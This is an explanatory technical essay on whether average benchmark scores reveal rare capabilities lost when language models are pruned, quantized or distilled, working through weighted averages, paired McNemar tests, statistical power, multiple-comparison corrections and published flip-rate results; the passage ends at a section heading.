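# Whether average benchmark scores can detect rare capabilities in pruned or distilled models

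## Pruning, distillation and what an average score measures

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or cheaper to run while keeping as much of its performance as possible. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, because these are so expensive to run. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) gives the example of a model with 175 billion weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. At sixteen bits per weight, the model takes up at least 320 gigabytes of memory and needs five graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Pruning reduces the memory needed by removing parts of the network, and distillation does so by training a smaller network to imitate the larger one. Quantization keeps every part but stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance four instead of sixteen.

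Developers usually check whether a compressed model is still good enough by running it and the original on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and comparing the average scores. If the averages are close, the compressed model passes. But the average could stay the same even if the model lost an ability that few of the questions need, such as translating a minor language or spotting an unusual drug interaction. There is some reason to suspect that pruning in particular would damage these abilities first, because it begins with the parts of the model that contribute least on ordinary text.

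### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks, and each block adds something to the vector.

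The first block, attention, consists of several attention heads. Each head computes a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" can take up information about the noun that "it" stands for. The second, the feed-forward block, multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the block's neurons, and each activation sets how much of that neuron's output vector the block adds to the sum. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

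A component is any part that can be removed from the model: a single weight, a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in a weight matrix (one of the simple patterns into which linear algebra splits the matrix). A model with a component missing still runs because the blocks add their outputs. If a layer is removed, the vector passes to the next layer without the missing layer's contribution. How much harm this does depends on the input. A neuron whose activation is near zero on most text contributes almost nothing there, so removing it has little effect on that text, but it may change the answer on the few texts where the neuron is strongly active.

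### Pruning: score, rank, remove

A pruning method first gives each component an importance score, meant to estimate how much worse the model would perform without it. It then ranks the components and removes the lowest until the model reaches the target size. Some methods then train the remaining model further to recover lost quality. Sparsity is the share of weights removed. The many components at the bottom of the ranking form the low-importance tail.

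Pruning methods differ mostly in how they score weights. Magnitude pruning, the oldest method in common use, scores each weight by its absolute size and removes the smallest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain why this can mislead, using a neuron with two inputs that computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If, for example, the weights are 0.1 and 0.5 and the inputs are typically 100 and 1, magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller. The output then typically falls from 10.5 to 0.5, whereas removing the second weight would have lowered it only to 10.

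Their own method, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$ over a calibration set. The calibration set is a small sample of text that the developer runs through the intact model (128 passages of web text in the paper's set-up). Wanda compares each weight only with the others that feed the same output, and removes the same share of weights from each of these groups. A weight tends to score low if its input is seldom large.

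SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh) removes weights layer by layer and adjusts the remaining ones so that each layer's output on the calibration text changes as little as possible. It scores each weight by the error left after this adjustment, so even a large weight can rank low if its neighbours can reproduce its contribution. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removes whole layers instead. It scores each layer as one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving it, then deletes the layers that change their input least.

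In their basic form, Wanda and SparseGPT are unstructured pruning methods, which set individual weights to zero and leave the matrices the same shape. Structured pruning removes layers, heads or neurons. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, 2026) notes that structured pruning makes a model faster on ordinary hardware, while scattered zeros usually need special hardware or software to save any time. The paper also describes NVIDIA's Minitron approach, which scores components by the size of their activations, removes the lowest-scoring ones, and then retrains the smaller network with the intact model as its guide.

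A component's low score depends partly on how its importance is measured, so "the low-importance tail" always means the tail under a particular score and sample of text. The first weight in the two-input example is in the tail for magnitude pruning but near the top for Wanda. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue against treating redundancy as a fixed property of a network, since a different calibration set-up marks different layers for removal. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the best layers to remove also depend on the repair that follows.

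### Distillation: teacher, student, transfer set

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name. A large model, the teacher, processes a chosen collection of inputs, the transfer set, and for each input it produces a probability for every possible answer. A smaller model, the student, trains to reproduce those probabilities. They carry more information than a bare label does. In an example from Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, the teacher gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit, and from these the student can pick up that this cat looks rather like a fox. In the standard form, training minimises

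$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(p_S(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_T(x_i)\,\Vert\,p_S(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives the correct label $y_i$ a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities $p_S$ are from the teacher's $p_T$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Distillation has two common variants for language models. In token-level distillation, the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position in a text. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher usually writes whole answers, and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary text.

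The sum at the front of the formula makes the training objective an average too. If one example in ten thousand requires some ability, one ten-thousandth of the terms involve it. If no example requires it, the objective does not directly constrain the student on inputs that do, and the student's behaviour on them depends on how it generalises.

The worry about low-importance components therefore doesn't carry over unchanged to distillation. A student with fresh weights inherits no components from its teacher, so there is no ranking of components and no low-ranked tail to remove. A capability could instead be lost because the transfer set barely covers it, or because the student is too small to learn everything the teacher can do. Both worries apply when developers prune a model and then distill the original into the pruned version, as in Minitron. Whether the student regains a capability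 lost in pruning depends partly on what the transfer set contains.

### Accuracy, perplexity and two kinds of average

Two measures dominate the checking of compressed models. Accuracy is the share of test questions, or items, that a model answers correctly; on multiple-choice items its answer is typically the option to which it gives the highest probability. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts running text:

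$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

The sum runs over the $T$ tokens of the text, and each term is the log-probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and lower is better. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) note in *UNICOMP* that much of the compression literature relies on perplexity over Wikipedia text and on benchmarks of factual recall and single-step reasoning.

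Perplexity changes with any change in the probabilities of the tokens in the text, whereas accuracy changes only when the model's chosen answer goes from right to wrong or back. Perplexity is therefore more sensitive to small changes, but it averages over tokens, and most tokens in running text are routine ones such as articles and word endings. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues call perplexity a standard first indicator but warn that it does not reliably capture reasoning or the retrieval of knowledge.

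People often quote an average accuracy without saying whether it is an item average or a task average. An item average counts every question equally. A task average is the mean of the accuracies on each task, so it counts every task equally. Suppose a suite has one task with 900 items and another with 100, and the intact model scores 80% on the long task and 60% on the short one. Its item average is 78% and its task average is 70%. If compression leaves accuracy on the long task unchanged but cuts accuracy on the short one to 40%, the item average falls two points, to 76%, and the task average falls ten, to 60%. The drops differ because each item in the short task has a weight of 1/1,000 in the item average and 1/200 in the task average.

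Task averages are common in this field. Sun and colleagues summarise their pruned models by mean accuracy over seven tasks. Von Rad and colleagues divide the compressed model's accuracy on each benchmark by the intact model's and then average the ratios, so a fall from 40% to 20% counts as much as a fall from 80% to 40%. If a rare capability has a small task of its own, both methods give it more weight than an average over items would. But if a slice, meaning a subset of items that all need one particular capability, makes up 1% of every task, it carries 1% of the weight under either an item average or a task average.

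### Three meanings of "rare"

Discussions of what compression destroys tend to slide between three properties. A capability can be rare in the training data, because few documents exercise it. It can be rare in the benchmark, because few items need it. Or it can be tail-dependent, which means that it fails when the low-importance tail is removed, however often people need it. Only the first two are kinds of rarity at all. (There is also rarity in use, the share of real requests that need the capability, and this is what the people who run the model presumably care about. It need not match either of the other two.)

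The definitions allow a capability to be rare or tail-dependent without being both, as two hypothetical examples show. A model might add up figures in a text, a common skill, using many thousands of small weights, none of which matters much alone. This skill would be tail-dependent but not rare, and an ordinary average would drop if pruning damaged it. Conversely, the model might retrieve the name of a village that occurs in a dozen training documents through a few components that have high scores because it also uses them for other things. This fact would be rare but would survive pruning.

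Rarity in the benchmark is an even looser measure, because it depends on what the test's builders chose to include. An English-language benchmark may contain no Polish grammar even when the model's training data has plenty of it, and graduate-level chemistry may have its own test despite being scarce in the training data.

### Three links and two errors

The worry about averages rests on three claims. The first is that rare capabilities depend on components with low importance scores. This is plausible because the scores reflect typical text, so a component that matters only on unusual text is unlikely to score high. But rare knowledge might instead share components with common knowledge, as in the village example. The second claim is that compression destroys these capabilities. This doesn't necessarily follow from the first, because SparseGPT's adjustments or retraining could compensate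 for what was removed. The third is that the benchmark gives these capabilities too little weight for their loss to show in the average.

The first claim needs evidence from experiments that remove components and record what fails, the second from comparisons of models before and after compression on the relevant slice, and the third mostly from arithmetic and statistics. The first two claims concern how often losses occur and where to look for them. Whether the average would reveal a given loss depends only on the third, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the capability was in the tail. Refuting the first claim would therefore remove one reason to expect hidden losses, but it would not show that an average can detect them.

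An average score can hold steady even when a model has lost a capability. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, uses the term "retention assumption" for the inference that a student model has kept the teacher's relevant capabilities because it matches the teacher on the main metric. Wang argues that this inference is logically invalid, since two models can reach similar totals and still fail on different inputs. The error is dangerous in practice because developers now deploy distilled models as substitutes for the larger systems. A hospital that switches to a cheaper model because the average is unchanged may not discover that the model misses a drug interaction until it affects a patient.

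A drop in the average can also mislead a developer into thinking a rare capability is lost, when only common skills have suffered. A steady score is not much better as evidence that the capability survived if too few test items cover it to move the average. Mistaking an intact capability for a lost one gets less attention, probably because nobody is obviously hurt, but it can be expensive. A company that wants a model mainly for one unusual language may reject a compressed version that still handles the language perfectly, and go on paying for five processors.

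## When a lost capability disappears in an average

Anyone who knows what a benchmark contains can calculate, without running any models, how much losing one capability would change the average score. The calculation needs only the capability's weight in the average and the size of the loss. Distinguishing the loss from noise also takes some statistics.

### The average as a weighted sum

Divide a benchmark into slices that do not overlap, so that every item belongs to exactly one. Slice $s$ has a weight $w_s$, which in an item average is simply its share of the items. If the intact model's accuracy on the slice is $a_s$ and the compressed model's is $a'_s$, the average falls by

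$$\sum_s w_s a_s - \sum_s w_s a'_s = \sum_s w_s L_s, \qquad L_s = a_s - a'_s$$

A slice that improves has a negative $L_s$. If only one slice changes, with weight $w$ and loss $L$, the average falls by $w \times L$.

In a benchmark of 10,000 items, 20 might require the model to spot a rare drug interaction. Suppose the intact model answers 18 of the 20 correctly (90%) and the compressed model answers 2 (10%). The questions must be open-ended, because a model guessing among four options would still get about a quarter right. These items have a weight of 0.002 in the average, and accuracy on them falls by 0.8, so the average falls by 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points, if the other results don't change. The developer would see the score fall from, say, 50.00% to 49.84%, although the capability has almost disappeared.

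Now suppose the same 20 items form one of 20 equally weighted tasks in a suite. This change in grouping alone raises their weight from 0.2% to 5%, and the average falls by 4 points, which few developers would overlook. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) applies the same reasoning to item averages, arguing that they understate the loss of rare answers because common knowledge dominates them.

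Working backwards from the average to the slices is harder, because the sum is one equation with as many unknowns as there are slices. A fall of 0.16 points is consistent with the near-total loss of the drug-interaction capability, but also with a loss of 0.16 points on every slice. If no slice improved, $w_s L_s$ can't exceed the total fall, so a fall of exactly 0.16 points would rule out a drop from 100% to zero on any slice that makes up more than 0.16% of the benchmark. Developers can't establish much more than this from the average alone, and in practice they know neither the exact fall nor whether any slice improved.

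A lost capability can go undetected in an average score for four reasons. The benchmark may contain no items that need the capability, or too few to distinguish the loss from noise. Gains on other items may offset the loss. Or the original model may already have failed the relevant items, so the score on them cannot fall.

### No items that need the capability

Suppose a benchmark's builders draw items at random from a large pool, and a share $w$ of the pool needs the capability. One draw misses the capability with probability $1-w$, so $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability

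$$(1-w)^n \approx e^{-wn}$$

For $w$ = 1/10,000 and $n$ = 1,000, about 90% of benchmarks built this way would contain no items on the capability, so losing it could not change their averages. For a 95% chance of including at least one item, $wn$ has to be about 3, which means 30,000 items. Even then, the benchmark would contain only about three relevant items, which is too few to show much.

In the formula, $w$ is the capability's share of the pool from which the builders drew the benchmark items, not its share of real requests. If the pool omits the capability, $w$ is zero, and drawing more items from it cannot reveal the loss.

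### Flips and the paired comparison

The drug-interaction benchmark does have relevant items, but 16 newly wrong answers are hard to notice among the other answers that change. Some answers change even without compression. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of the items flipped between right and wrong. Serving the model with different software, on different hardware or on one processor instead of eight raised the flip rate to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Rounding causes these flips. Adding the same 16-bit numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the differences build up through the layers until they change a close decision. Compression usually adds many more flips, in both directions.

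How much noise the flips create depends on how the developer compares the two scores. The naive way is to treat them as results from two unrelated tests and add their variances. At an accuracy near 50% and 10,000 items, this puts the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) at $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/10{,}000}$, or 0.71 points. But both models took the same test, and most items that are hard for one are hard for the other. A paired comparison makes use of this by subtracting the scores item by item. Each item contributes +1 if it broke, −1 if it healed and 0 otherwise. The mean of these numbers is the net loss $d$, and their variance is $p - d^2$, where $p$ is the flip rate. Since $d^2$ is tiny, the standard error is close to

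$$\sqrt{p/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of items. (The letter $p$ always stands for the flip rate here and has nothing to do with p-values.) With a flip rate of 10% the standard error is 0.32 points, less than half the naive figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement "free", since the developer has run both models on the same questions anyway. It isn't enough for the drug interactions, though, where the loss of 0.16 points is only half a standard error.

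### The exact one-sided McNemar test

The statistician Quinn McNemar described a test for paired right-or-wrong results in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues adapted it to compressed models. The developer counts the broken items, $b$, and the healed items, $c$, and ignores the rest. If the two models are equally accurate on items of this kind, a flip is as likely to be a broken item as a healed one, so the flips behave like tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that such a coin, tossed $b+c$ times, lands heads at least $b$ times:

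$$\text{p-value} = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The test is exact because it uses these binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation. It is one-sided because only a surplus of broken items counts as evidence.

In the running example, a flip rate of 10% gives 1,000 flips. All 16 flips among the drug-interaction items are broken. If compression has no overall effect on the other items, their 984 flips should split about evenly. An exactly even split would bring the totals to 508 broken and 492 healed. A fair coin lands heads at least 508 times in 1,000 about 32% of the time, so these totals are no evidence of a loss.

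The 9,000 items that did not flip do not affect this. Both models got each of them right or both got it wrong, so these items add equally to the two averages. Kübler and colleagues confirm algebraically that deleting them multiplies the number of items by $p$ and the net loss by $1/p$, but leaves the ratio of the loss to its standard error unchanged.

They therefore recommend leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. They looked for such items in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with 12,032 questions, by running the intact Llama model ten times with some randomness in its choice of words. The score never changed on 5,604 questions. Without those questions, the test still contained 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that 4-bit quantization caused on the full test. Trimming greatly reduces the computation needed for routine testing, but it looks risky for rare capabilities. If the intact model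 has a reliable skill, it will answer the relevant items correctly in all ten runs, and trimming will remove them. The 356 flips that the trimmed test missed may have been among the most informative.

### Power

The power formula gives the probability that the test reports a loss of a given size. Dividing the observed net loss by its standard error gives a number that varies around $\sqrt{N/p}\,d$ with a standard deviation of about 1. The test reports a loss when this number exceeds a critical value $t$, which is 1.645 if the developer accepts a 5% rate of false alarms. The power is therefore

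$$1 - \Phi\!\left(t - \sqrt{N/p}\; d\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For the drug interactions, $\sqrt{10{,}000/0.1} \times 0.0016$ is about 0.51, and the power is $1 - \Phi(1.14)$, or about 13%. The same test would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were no loss at all.

Power of 80%, the usual minimum, requires $\sqrt{N/p}\,d$ to reach about 2.49, so $N$ must be roughly 240,000 items, of which 480 would concern drug interactions. In the following table, the benchmark has 10,000 items, the flip rate is 10% and the loss is 80 points. Only the number of items that need the capability varies.

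| Items needing the capability | Fall in the average (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 81% |
| 200 | 1.60 | over 99% |

So on a benchmark of this size, the average reliably shows the near-total loss of a capability that 1% of the items require, but usually not the loss of one that only 0.2% require.

The power to detect a fixed net loss also falls as the flip rate rises, which Kübler and colleagues acknowledge may seem counterintuitive. For the drug interactions, the power would be about 30% with a flip rate of 2% and about 10% with a flip rate of 20%. A small loss is therefore harder to find when a compression method changes many answers in both directions.

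Most published comparisons use far fewer than 10,000 items. Card and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warned that small test sets in language research detect only large differences. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, turned the same mathematics into a planning rule for quantization. They assume a flip rate of 10% and a two-sided test, which needs slightly larger effects than a one-sided test. Under these assumptions, 80% power requires a net change of about 4 points on a 500-item benchmark and about 9 points on a 100-item benchmark. They also compared four models before and after 4-bit quantization on four benchmarks, with 500 items each. The largest of the 16 changes was 3.2 points, below the 4-point limit. They stress that this doesn't show that the changes were zero. They couldn't run the paired test on their own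 results because they had kept only the averages, not the item-by-item scores.

### Testing the twenty items alone

The developer can detect the loss by testing the 20 drug-interaction items by themselves. Sixteen of them broke and none healed. If a flip were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all 16 being breaks would be $(1/2)^{16}$, or about 0.000015. The average was a poor guide because it combined these 16 flips with 984 others unrelated to the capability.

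A developer who tests one slice will probably want to test many, but more tests produce more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 1,000 slices, about 50 would look damaged even if compression had harmed none of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of slices. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For 1,000 slices the threshold becomes 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, and the drug-interaction result still meets it.

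Correcting for the number of slices tested makes losses harder to detect in small slices. When every flip is a broken item, $k$ flips give a p-value of $(1/2)^k$. Five broken items are enough to pass the ordinary 5% threshold, but a slice that is one of 1,000 needs 15. A slice with fewer than 15 items that the intact model got right can therefore never pass, even if the capability is completely lost. The drug-interaction slice has 18 such items. If each of its 20 items has an 80% chance of breaking and none heals, at least 15 will break about 80% of the time. Testing these 20 items alone, with a strict correction for 999 other slices, gives about the same power as 240,000 items in an average.

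The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked two-sided versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test raised false alarms only 2% of the time on average, and it needed more pairs than the other versions to find a real effect. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In one of their medical examples, eight of 21 children changed status after a transplant, seven in one direction and one in the other. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version 0.039. In a slice where every flip is a broken item, mid-p halves the p-value, so the slice can reach the same p-value with one fewer broken item. The mid-p version's false alarm rate did not exceed 5%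 in any of the scenarios, but unlike the exact test, it is not guaranteed to stay within that limit.

Other corrections lose less statistical power than Bonferroni's. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers two. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999, and so on. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. The library applies either one to every comparison it ran, including those a user might have preferred to leave out of the report.

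### What the test found in real models

Kübler and colleagues tried their method on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. MMLU-Pro supplies nearly half of the items, while IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, supplies 2%. They propose three tests for reaching one verdict across benchmarks. The pooled test adds up the broken and healed items from all tasks. The max-drop test takes the task with the most significant surplus of broken items and uses simulated coin tosses to check how often the worst of six tasks would look that bad by chance. Fisher's method combines the tasks' p-values. In simulations with up to 20 tasks, the pooled test was the most powerful when performance fell equally on every task, and the max-drop test was when it fell on only one.

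| Model and change | Fall in the item average (points) | Flip rate | Pooled p-value | Max-drop p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, simple rerun | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights only | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 | 0.0009 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 |
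| Llama 8B base, pruned and distilled | 2.59 | 21.0% | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

The attention cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Storing it with 8 bits lowered the 8B model's score by 0.79 points, and the test leaves little doubt that the loss is real. Anyone who ignores losses under two points would have missed it. The flip rate alone would have been weak evidence of a loss, since the FP8 version flipped almost as many items without losing any accuracy.

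The paper's headline claim is that researchers can use its tests to confidently attribute a fall of just 0.3% to real degradation. This result comes from the 70B model with the 8-bit cache, which had 453 broken items and 395 healed ones among 20,282. The evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%, which they acknowledge could in principle raise the false-alarm rate to 15%. Tripling the smallest p-value to correct for this gives 0.075. They also tested thirteen altered models in the main experiment, so one borderline result would not be surprising. If the true loss were the size they observed, the power formula gives about a 64% chance of detecting it, so a repeat with new questions would miss it about one time in three.

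Even if this sensitivity is taken at face value, the average would probably still miss the loss of the drug-interaction capability. With 20,282 items, the 70B model's low flip rate and the same 0.16-point loss, the power to detect the drop is only about 30%.

The average score of the 8B model with 8-bit weights fell by 0.11 points, and the pooled test found no significant change. The max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014, mostly because of GPQA, a set of 1,192 graduate-level science questions. After compression, 17 GPQA answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. We would expect this pattern if compression had damaged a single narrow ability. The result would remain significant after correcting for the three tests, but not after correcting for the thirteen models. It is also possible that the intact model was guessing on most GPQA questions, since it scored 28.6% and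 guessing among four options would give about 25%.

### Gains that cancel the loss

If compression destroys the drug-interaction capability but slightly improves everything else, a gain of 0.16 percentage points on the other 9,980 items is enough to cancel the loss. That gain means about 16 more items change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The true net loss $d$ is then zero, so $\sqrt{N/p}\,d$ is zero for every $N$. Even with a billion items in the same mix, a test would indicate a loss only at the 5% false-alarm rate. Adding items helps when chance changes elsewhere hide the loss, but when systematic gains cancel it, more items only make the estimate of zero net loss more precise.

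In the pruned and distilled Llama in the table, two weights in every group of four neighbours are zero. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 5,761 difficult reasoning items, 636 answers went from right to wrong and 641 went from wrong to right. More than a fifth of the results changed, but accuracy only moved from 46.42% to 46.50%. Many of the changes may be guesses that came out differently the second time. The total can't show whether some of the newly wrong answers depended on the same capability.

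The gains and losses across the six benchmarks were larger. Accuracy on hard maths problems fell by a third, from 19.0% to 12.7%, while accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about short stories, rose from 38.5% to 46.6%, and IFEval rose from 8.0% to 13.3%. The item average fell by 2.59 points because MMLU-Pro and the maths benchmark have many items. But the simple mean of the six task scores was 29.1% for the intact model and 29.5% for the compressed one, so a developer who reported the task average, as many do, would have reported a small improvement. Weighting tasks equally made the drug-interaction loss easier to see but hid the maths loss here, so neither kind of average is safer in general.

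Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, found a similar split after removing feed-forward neurons from two small Llama 3.2 models. Accuracy on academic knowledge and school maths problems fell. At the setting Martra considers the best balance, IFEval scores rose from 10.4% to 15.2% in the smaller model and from 9.4% to 13.1% in the larger. Scores on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness also tended to rise as knowledge scores fell, but Martra attributes this to the way the test is scored, not to greater truthfulness. In an average, even an artificial gain like this offsets a real loss.

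The remedy is to look at the slices separately. The max-drop test does this for whole tasks, so it could find the lost mathematics. It would miss a loss offset by a gain within the same task, because it uses each task's net count. Kübler and colleagues note that the results of both this test and Fisher's method depend on how the user divides the benchmark into tasks.

### Items the intact model already failed

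A slice can lose no more accuracy than the intact model had on it. If the intact model had answered only 2 of the 20 drug-interaction questions correctly, the average could have fallen by at most 0.02 points. The limit is lower for multiple-choice questions because random guessing still gets some answers right. On those questions, a slice can lose at most roughly the intact model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing.

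Some models in Zhuang and colleagues' comparison scored near chance before quantization, so their scores could hardly fall. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, the 2.7-billion-weight OPT model scored 25.8% before quantization and 26.8% after, both about what guessing would give. The steady score is not evidence that quantization preserved OPT's knowledge of science, because the test had not detected any beforehand.

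The intact model may even have the capability but fail the items for some other reason. Kübler and colleagues left the maths problems out of their 70B comparison because the intact model scored close to zero. They attributed this to a "parsing mismatch", meaning that the scoring program could not read the answers properly. If they had kept the task, compression could have ruined the model's mathematics without changing the score. The same problem applies, less severely, to any skill that a model shows only some of the time. If the model solves a kind of problem in one attempt out of five and gets a single attempt at each item, losing the skill lowers its score on that slice by at most 20 points.

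Adding items of the same difficulty helps only a little, because the intact model will fail most of them too, and compression can only cause new failures on items that the intact model gets right. Developers can check for this problem before compressing the model by counting how many items it gets right in each slice.

### When nothing has broken

Suppose the compressed model had instead correctly answered all 18 drug-interaction questions that the intact model got right. This would not establish that the capability survived, because compression could still break such items at a low rate. If that rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no broken items among $n$ is $(1-r)^n$, the same expression that gave the chance of missing a capability altogether. That chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. After zero failures in $n$ trials, the failure rate is therefore below $3/n$ with 95% confidence,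 a result known as the rule of three.

For 18 items the rule gives 17%, but the approximation works best above about 30 trials, and the exact figure here is 15%. So a model could get a perfect result on this slice and still miss about one in seven of the interactions it used to catch. To lower the limit to 1%, the developer would need about 300 items that the intact model gets right, with no failures.

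Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is free of a suspected harm, and recommends using the rule to put an upper limit on the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule also applies to subgroups, with the size of the subgroup as the sample size. If a side effect does not occur in a trial of 3,000 patients, only 18 of whom are over eighty, the result limits the risk for patients over eighty to about 15%, not 0.1%. Likewise, the other 9,980 items in the benchmark do not tighten the limit for drug interactions.

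The limit is a worst case, not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. The rule applies only when there are no failures. Equivalence tests, which fix a tolerance in advance, allow for a few failures.

### What the formulas assume

All these calculations treat the items as independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. In a reading test, several questions may be about the same passage. A multilingual test may contain the same problem in ten languages. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for such clusters, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio of the corrected standard error to the naive one was 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage. These ratios are for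 the scores of single models, and the ratio for a difference between two models could be smaller or larger. If clustering tripled the standard error in the running example, the number of items needed would rise from 240,000 to more than two million.

Clustering distorts p-values most in small slices. Suppose all 20 drug-interaction questions concern one patient's record, and the compressed model misreads one line of it. That single mistake could make it fail 16 questions. Those failures would effectively be one coin toss rather than 16, so the proper p-value would be 0.5 instead of 0.000015.

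Miller gives a clustered version of the paired standard error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares it with a mixed-effects model, which estimates a single variance shared by all clusters. According to the paper, Miller's formula remains correct when some passages have highly redundant questions and others do not, while the single variance is then only an approximation. Another way to account for clustering is to resample whole clusters, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions that come in several paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a developer's standard error is half what it should be, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 21%.

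Rerunning a benchmark does not add new items to it. Kübler and colleagues give the example of a model that produces the same answers every time. If a developer counts each rerun as fresh data, the p-value for a slight surplus of broken items can become arbitrarily small, even though the reruns add no information. Kübler and colleagues first average the runs for each item. They then replace the coin-toss calculation with a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two models' scores at random to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

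The correction for 1,000 slices also assumes that the developer named the slices before looking at the results. The running example has about 500 broken items, nearly all of them due to ordinary noise. Anyone who reads through the list will find 16 with something in common, such as a mention of rivers or a three-digit answer. Tested as a slice, those 16 would produce the same p-value as the drug interactions, and dividing the threshold by 1,000 would not help, because someone could have picked from far more than 1,000 slices. Developers can still use the results to discover new slices, as long as they then test each one on items they did not use to find it.

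## What item-by-item records of published scores show

The drug-interaction example assumed that compression flips a tenth of the answers. Records of real models show that this is a normal amount, even when the average hardly moves. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the flip rate as a measure of compression. The paper compared five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion weights, with quantized versions of themselves. Across seven benchmarks, six quantization schemes changed the average accuracy by at most 2 points but flipped up to 13.6% of the answers. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and kept the activations at 16, left nearly all the answers unchanged.

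These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the count by 19% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and by 43% on MMLU, a four-option test of 57 academic subjects.

Dutta and colleagues also pruned a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and tested it on MMLU. As they removed its last layers one by one, the flip rate rose almost linearly, although accuracy barely changed at first. Pruning with Wanda gave similar results as sparsity increased. They tested pruning on fewer models and tasks than quantization, so the evidence on pruning is more limited.

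### Why gains and losses nearly balance

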